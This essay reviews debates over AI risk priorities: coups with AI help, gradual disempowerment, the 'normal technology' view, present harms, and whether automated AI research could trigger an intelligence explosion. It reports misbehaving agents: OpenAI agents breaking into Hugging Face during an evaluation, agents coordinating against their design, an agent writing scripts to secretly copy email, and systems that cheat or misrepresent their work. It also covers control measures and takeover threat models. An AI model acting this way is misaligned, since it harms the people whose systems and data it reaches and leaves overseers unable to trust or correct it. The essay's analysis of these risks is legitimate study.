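William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect rapid progress, but they think several developments besides alignment could also determine how the future goes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they reject an all-or-nothing view that they attribute to many people who expect superintelligence. On that view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and aligned AI solves every other problem.

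They think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their worry doesn't depend on the feedback loop that Christiano describes, because their conservative scenario reaches that pace without it.

To convey what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. History would take the same course in less time if everything sped up equally, but people don't think or learn ten times faster. The effect would be more like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

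Besides AI takeover, their main challenges are:

- **New weapons.** These include engineered pathogens, far larger nuclear arsenals and insect-sized drones. One armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- **Concentrated power.** A country, a company or even one person could come to dominate everyone else.
- **Locked-in values.** A regime with AI surveillance and AI enforcers whose loyalty never wavered might last indefinitely.
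- **Digital minds.** Societies may have to decide what rights AI systems should have before anyone knows whether they are conscious.
- **Space.** Whoever first claims the resources of the solar system, or of other stars, might be able to keep them for good.
- **Competition.** Rivalry could reward whoever takes the biggest risks, or push everyone to hand more decisions to AI, as in gradual disempowerment.
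- **Damaged public reasoning.** AI could persuade people of falsehoods, or make them so suspicious that they ignore good advice.

They add the challenge of sharing the gains widely, and expect others that nobody has thought of yet.

These challenges aren't equally permanent. People can rebuild trust in public information more easily than they can take back a star system from a well-defended owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't rank the challenges by how much an extra year of work on each would achieve, and they agree that some can wait. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive late enough that preparing for it now has limited value. Their argument is a good reason to keep some people working on problems other than alignment, but it doesn't show how many.

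### A coup with AI's help

A seizure of power by a small group is probably the strongest rival to AI takeover as the top priority among AI risks. It could be quick and permanent, and it doesn't require misaligned AI. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this risk.

Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can desert or change sides. AI that obeyed one person could do much of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this might happen. A head of government could turn automated forces against the constitution. An insider at the company that builds those forces could hide instructions in their software, or a foreign power could hack them. A leading AI company might build its own army if robots could run the factories that make more robots.

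Kulveit and colleagues describe the same underlying problem, that rulers stop needing the people they rule, but in a coup somebody plans it. Technical progress on alignment could even make one easier if it only made AI reliably do what its operator wanted, because the plotters would need obedient AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the danger of a human coup will arise before that of AI takeover. An AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some power, so a coup with willing human partners should become possible at a lower level of AI capability. This seems right, but the interval between the two dangers might be short in a fast takeoff, and a coup also needs people who are both ruthless enough to attempt it and well placed to succeed.

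The value of preventing a coup depends on what would have happened otherwise. If misaligned AI would have taken over a few months later anyway, stopping the human plotters gains very little. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that successful coups would more often replace a good outcome than an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could keep the power. If the AI handed the power over, that would be evidence that alignment was working and that the world might have avoided both kinds of takeover without the coup. By the same reasoning, a coup attempt with badly aligned AI could itself cause an AI takeover.

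Most successful coups have not been permanent. Dictators die, their supporters lose faith, and foreign rivals put pressure on the regime. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could weaken all of these limits. A dictator's AI supporters could keep the same values for as long as someone kept copying them, and explosive growth could turn a small economic lead into an overwhelming one. But to be irreversible for humanity as a whole, a coup would have to lead to control of most of the world. A coup in a small country without advanced AI of its own would be much less likely to do that than one in the United States or China.

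### Whether slow harm can be corrected

Someone who puts sudden AI takeover first can accept that all these dangers are real and still argue that they can wait. People who have years to notice that AI is eroding their influence can vote, strike, pass laws and change course, but they could do none of this after a misaligned superintelligence took over. Policies on digital rights or the ownership of asteroids would no longer matter either. An aligned superintelligence could help with whatever problems were left, so on this view solving alignment first is the best way to address them.

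Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gives some support to the first part of this reply, although he isn't arguing for putting sudden takeover first. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas real societies interpret new technologies, argue about them and organise for or against them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may still decide not to walk through.

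Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's curve of mounting disruption includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. But neither work estimates how strong the resistance would be. That matters because a society that responded to the first wave of mass unemployment by restricting automation would be on a very different path from the one either work describes.

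He doesn't conclude that resistance would make everyone safe. He thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off a social upheaval before any such system exists, just as customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond differently to the claim that other problems can wait, arguing that some opportunities disappear early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and the people in office when an intelligence explosion begins will probably still be there for most of it. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the US and China each thought they might win a race to superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, and so agree in advance to share. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to agree. A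 human coup could prevent later solutions even more completely, since the plotters would control whatever superintelligence came next and could refuse to let it restore the balance of power.

Slow harm can also destroy the ability to correct it, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a distinctive feature of gradual disempowerment. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protest works partly because soldiers may refuse to suppress it. The history of societies recovering from terrible institutions makes Jedlička's point about resistance plausible, but all of those institutions needed people and tended to fail if they treated them badly enough. That history is much weaker evidence about a society whose institutions don't need people.

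This doesn't show that correction would fail. Early on, people would still have nearly all their present influence, and limiting how far armies or governments could automate would be far easier than it would be later. But people could act only between noticing the problem and losing the means to address it, and that period could be a small part of a thirty-year decline. If wages and public services kept improving for most of that time, people might not notice until late.

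Gradual disempowerment would have much more time to develop in a takeoff lasting ten or twenty years than in one lasting six months, when most firms and governments would hardly have begun to reorganise around AI. In the faster case, the more immediate dangers would be AI takeover and a human coup. Gradual disempowerment could also make a later AI takeover easier because the AI would start with more power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in discussing whether to give AI systems more freedom. Keeping people in charge of armies and power grids would therefore protect against some of the sudden dangers as well as the slow ones.

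## The case for present harms and general resilience

Two other groups of critics start from concerns other than permanent harm. One expects AI to change society over decades and wants governments to get better at absorbing shocks of every kind. The other focuses on people AI is already harming, and suspects that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid responsibility. The two groups don't always agree. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the first group's central idea from a position closer to the second group's.

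### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

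Their argument depends on separating four stages that forecasts often combine, even though progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of its use through the economy as organisations rearrange their work around it.

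Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

They expect similar delays for AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put unfinished cars on the roads. Many organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn each line of work separately.

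One objection is that generative AI has already spread fast. About 40% of US adults had adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology.

All this is an argument for a slow *impact* takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, although they expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about what might happen inside an AI company, where developers can use a new model for their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

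In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. For misuse, they rely on an argument other than slow adoption.

### Preparing without a forecast

The argument is for *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Suppose a fraudster asks a language model for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish this from a marketing request, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings work better because they operate where the harm would occur. Similarly, suppliers who screen orders for synthetic biology materials make an attack harder whether the attacker got the plan from an AI or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would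 also give some protection against a misaligned AI.

They contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI. Examples include licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. If restrictions delay the spread by only a few months, they argue, it is urgent to prepare for the restrictions to fail. Restrictions might also leave many applications dependent on a handful of models, so that one flaw would expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

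Some policies would help in one future and do damage in another. Open models, for example, give more people the means to defend themselves and stop a few companies from holding all the power, but they might also make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with "no regret" measures, which help either way, and would also cautiously promote competition and open releases while staying ready to change course.

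Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common alternative of multiplying each outcome's estimated probability by how bad it would be, because they don't think anyone can estimate those probabilities usefully for AI. An insurer has records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no similar record or precise model, which helps to explain why estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They also think it is illegitimate for a liberal state to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

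They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might reveal whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty. They don't want people to stop studying speculative risks. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern and said he was glad people were researching them.

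Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of risk estimates is reasonable, and Christiano calls his own subjective. But people still have to decide what to do about a risk they refuse to estimate, and a government that allows open releases is also betting that the danger is small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the *median* outcome. Christiano also thinks a catastrophe in the next three years is unlikely, so he could accept their forecast and still put preventing a catastrophe first.

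### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The agent incidents of summer 2026 fit this view poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the risks of AI come primarily from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to those risks. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so the harm didn't depend on any business adopting them.

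In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, which led them to underestimate how fast it could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now think agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this is likely enough to justify urgent action.

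They still defend the framework, arguing that the incidents support its prediction of continuity because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They also say that known methods of *AI control* would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Control means safeguards outside the model, such as limits on which systems an agent can reach, whereas alignment changes the model itself. They expect extra investment to achieve more in control than in alignment, and want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think control is solved, or that it will keep pace with AI's abilities unless companies and governments invest in it.

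The admission about precautions is the most important one. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be worth using. If OpenAI left out precautions that already existed, commercial incentives are a weaker safeguard than they supposed. Their new emphasis on liability and rules for how companies are run is a sensible response.

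The evidence for continuity is also narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. By their own account, the agents people caught were bad at hiding, so catching them is little evidence that people would catch an AI patient enough to carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### When there is nobody left to recover

The strongest reply to the resilience argument is that a society can recover only if it can still act. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to absorb a shock while keeping essentially the same function and structure. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack because the staff still run the hospital. If AI systems had permanently taken control of the institutions that repair damage, nobody would be able to repair it.

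Resilience would still help against a takeover, because better-defended power grids and laboratories would make one harder to carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor include preventive measures of this kind. The reply is a stronger objection to their advice to promote open releases now and change course if necessary. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and in a takeoff lasting months a government might not change course in time.

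*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes several of these points. It argues that control would not be enough without alignment, and that people should not give speculative risks a low priority or put off preparing for dangers that aren't yet immediate.

The asteroid example helps the critics. When astronomers first reported the 2% risk, they had about seven years to take more measurements and, if necessary, prepare a response. Waiting was reasonable because better information was almost certain to arrive before the asteroid did. Research on misalignment may not produce answers in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that it will, because AI will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. The strength of that reply depends on whether developers wait for the results, and in July 2026 the agents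 caused harm by attacking systems that no one had entrusted to them.

### People whom AI has already harmed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people solely because of a face-recognition match.

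Cases like this are the basis of the second view. The victim can be identified, somebody is responsible, and a court or regulator can act now. People can also check later whether the remedy worked. None of this is true of extinction, so an hour spent on a documented harm is much more likely to help someone.

In a 2023 statement, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies choose to do. They were answering an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose more about their systems and take responsibility for the results. In the same year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that technologists alone shouldn't decide which risks count.

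Bender has since criticised how journalists covered the warnings of 2026. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the essay, journalists ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics, and assume that people in the industry know best because they build the technology.

Critics also argue that focusing on hypothetical dangers serves AI companies' interests. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026) calls superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until nobody holds it. Discussion of what AI might one day decide to do, on this view, draws attention away from what its makers are deciding now. An earlier essay in The Wire Science argues that a company gives up far less by warning of a hypothetical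 danger than by dealing with harms it is already causing.

These are good reasons to look closely at what companies propose, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. A company can profit from a true warning, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who give the starkest warnings, don't run AI companies. The argument is more useful for judging policies. The suspicion looks justified if a company talks about extinction but resists any rule that would cost it money, and weaker if the company accepts expensive limits.

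Critics of the industry also disagree about whether the warnings are a distraction. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Even The Contrarian concedes that the latest alarm has made more lawmakers take regulation seriously and led to new action in states and cities.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar priority from a different premise. They argue that if AI is normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. They compare this shift in focus with Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, but think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that resilience has an important role in dealing with these more diffuse harms. They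 don't oppose regulation as such, and a legal review in Jotwell points out that their objections to strict AI safety laws don't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 participants that tested part of this argument. Participants read accounts of AI as a threat to humanity's existence, then reported how much they worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If existential warnings distract people from other problems, those who have just read one should worry less about immediate harms.

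Participants in the study remained concerned about present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, and consistently gave them priority over existential ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. Gilardi said the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or unemployment, but much weaker evidence about politics. Someone can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on face recognition, and a research grant goes to one project or another. Opinion surveys don't measure these choices. Legislators and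 research funders may also react differently from survey participants, because they hear the same arguments for years, often from lobbyists.

Researchers could test the political version by comparing hearings, bills and grants before and after a surge in extinction warnings. But even a fall in spending on present harms wouldn't prove much without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

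Evidence also suggests that extinction warnings are a poor way to get people involved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy or communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed, but they did test them on people. If they are right, someone whose main fear is extinction may have practical reasons to campaign on present harms too.

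### Measures both sides support

Much of what these critics want would also help people who fear a sudden takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor list measures that would help whatever happens, including early warning systems, mandatory AI incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In their reply to Thompson, they add outside audits and legal protection for independent safety researchers as points of agreement, although they had seen no concrete US federal action on these. Christiano wants developers to share evidence about risk, and Gebru and Bender have long argued for greater transparency.

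An OpenAI disclosure of 18 November 2026 shows why incident reports are useful to people with different priorities. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026), an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected but wasn't certain that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. An alignment researcher would want to know why the training had this effect, while a privacy regulator would want to know whose email the agent could reach.

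The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had announced its own system for disclosing such incidents. But the system is voluntary, so the company decides what to reveal. News reports don't fill the gap well because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, journalists cover only some of the failures. A legal duty to report could require companies to disclose the same kinds of incident whether or not the press would cover them.

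Outside auditors may find things a company has missed or would rather not publish. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the Hugging Face incident and found that agents meant to work separately had divided up tasks and shared discoveries. Auditors with similar access could also check whether a system discriminates against job applicants or exposes private data. These checks take different skills and no team has time for all of them, so people who support outside audits may still disagree about what auditors should examine first.

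## How likely a fast takeoff is

Researchers have studied one possible cause of a fast takeoff, a software-driven intelligence explosion, far more closely than the others. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up the next improvement, so progress accelerates dramatically without new hardware. Christiano's warning depends on this happening soon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, and an intelligence explosion would most clearly prove them wrong.

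Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a fast takeoff. But researchers can say fairly precisely what one would require, and some independent evidence from inside a leading AI company has been available since November 2026.

### The feedback loop

Each cycle adds to the automated research workforce, which could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. The paper's 22 authors include Pachocki and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan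 and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be wrong.

This feedback loop could be fast because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips ran better chip-design software, for example, but people still did most of the designing. As AI takes over more of AI research, each software improvement speeds up a larger part of the work.

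### When the loop speeds up

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Let $S$ be the level of AI software and $L$ the amount of research labour. The growth rate of software is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

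Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $S$. Replacing $L$ with $kS$ gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}S^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The growth rate rises with $S$ exactly when $r = \lambda/\beta$, the *returns to research effort*, is greater than 1. Each doubling of the software then takes less time than the one before. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time, and if $r < 1$, each takes longer than the last.

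In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The average across the subfields is 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$.

Chan and colleagues use these average exponents to work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

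The answer changes a lot with $r$. The table applies the same formula to four values of $r$, with $\beta$ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75 months | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 41 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 6 weeks |
| 1.4 | 17 months | 2 weeks |

All four values fall inside Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for two of the three subfields. The interval for the third starts just above 1. The historical data therefore favour acceleration, but they don't rule out progress fading after full automation.

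Even at 1.4, this isn't obviously a fast takeoff. Seventeen months falls between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's fast and slow categories, if takeoff starts when automation is complete. Christiano's picture of more than nine years of progress in six months is much more extreme. At the recent rate, nine years would be 24 doublings. The formula fits them all into about 19 months, with the last fifteen taking less than two months, but it also predicts infinite progress about a day later, so this part of the curve is the least trustworthy.

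However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when millions of automated researchers join a few thousand human ones. Such a jump could make the early months much faster.

### Why r itself is doubtful

Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when companies were also using far more computing power, or *compute*. Some progress that looks like better software may have depended on the extra compute. The Transformer, for instance, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. During a software-driven explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so the true value of $r$ might be lower than the historical one.

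Other omissions instead make a fast takeoff seem less likely. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, including better tools for it to use. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant researcher, this undervalues gains in ability.

Existing estimates of $S$ use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given ability. But the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, and nobody knows whether research effort improves both equally. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research labour by counting the people who published in each subfield, which could push the estimate up or down.

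Perhaps the most basic problem is that economists have checked formulas like this one against growth of a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would take the formulas far outside that range.

### What could hold the loop back

The calculation assumes that only ideas are scarce, but researchers also need compute to test them. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of the final training run. A company can then run at most a hundred informative tests with the compute of one final run, no matter how many automated researchers it has.

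Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for the tests and the final run by the same factor. But it isn't clear that experiments have to grow. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. Whether experiments must grow seems to be the most important open question about the loop, since the answer could rule out an explosion even if $r$ is well above 1.

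Data could run short too. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers were right. AI research has some of the same advantages, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the resulting model improves. Biology is harder because experiments on living things are slow and expensive. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is superhuman at software long before it is superhuman at most other things, making takeoff slower than predicted from the software figures alone.

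Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI made half of the work instantaneous and didn't help with the rest, research would only go twice as fast. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), shows that explosive growth is still possible in principle if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. But there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest of the research.

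The part of AI research most often named as hard to automate is choosing what to work on. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

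Finally, some steps take a long time, such as a leading company's training run, which can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. How much time these methods can save is unknown, and it makes a surprisingly large difference to what kind of explosion is possible.

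### How long each round takes

Formulas like the one above predict infinite progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this can happen only if the time it takes to go once round the loop, which he calls the *generation time*, shrinks towards zero.

The formula treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Capability could become infinite within a year only if one round of this produced an infinite gain, which is impossible, or if infinitely many rounds took place in that year.

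Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite period if they get shorter quickly enough. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and all of them together take four years. But rounds lasting a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

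Ord states the result as a theorem. If $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain in capability from it, growth becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

One condition can't make up for the other. If every round takes at least a second, growth always remains finite, however much each round achieves.

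Capability that grows in rounds never becomes infinite, but it can grow so fast that this would not matter to the people living through it. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level of capability. Starting from 1, the level reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast even without this kind of growth. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

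The shortest possible round limits how fast an explosion can eventually get. Ord thinks a likely course is that progress accelerates as machines replace people, settles at a much faster but steady growth rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the chips or the training data aren't good enough to support anything better.

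In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If training runs take three months, either the rounds would have to become several times shorter or each one would have to bring several doublings. Either is possible, but the formula simply assumes one of them happens.

### How far automation has got

AI companies already report a great deal of automation. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI and Google say they use AI in nearly all their technical work.

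These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research gets. AI could write nearly all of a company's code and hardly speed up its research if the researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (July 2026), uses a stricter test, which is whether AI could keep accelerating progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stopped growing. The authors call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and an intelligence explosion can't happen without it. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from automation hadn't reached that threshold, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

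AI systems have had mixed results on research tasks. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and they need human help to complete some tasks.

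### Twice as fast

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

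The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the recent acceleration look bigger than it is.

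The evidence for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation, but outsiders can't test them.

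Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That worry is sensible if an intelligence explosion is dangerous, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

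Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than METR found. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. The two numbers could both be roughly right. For example, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

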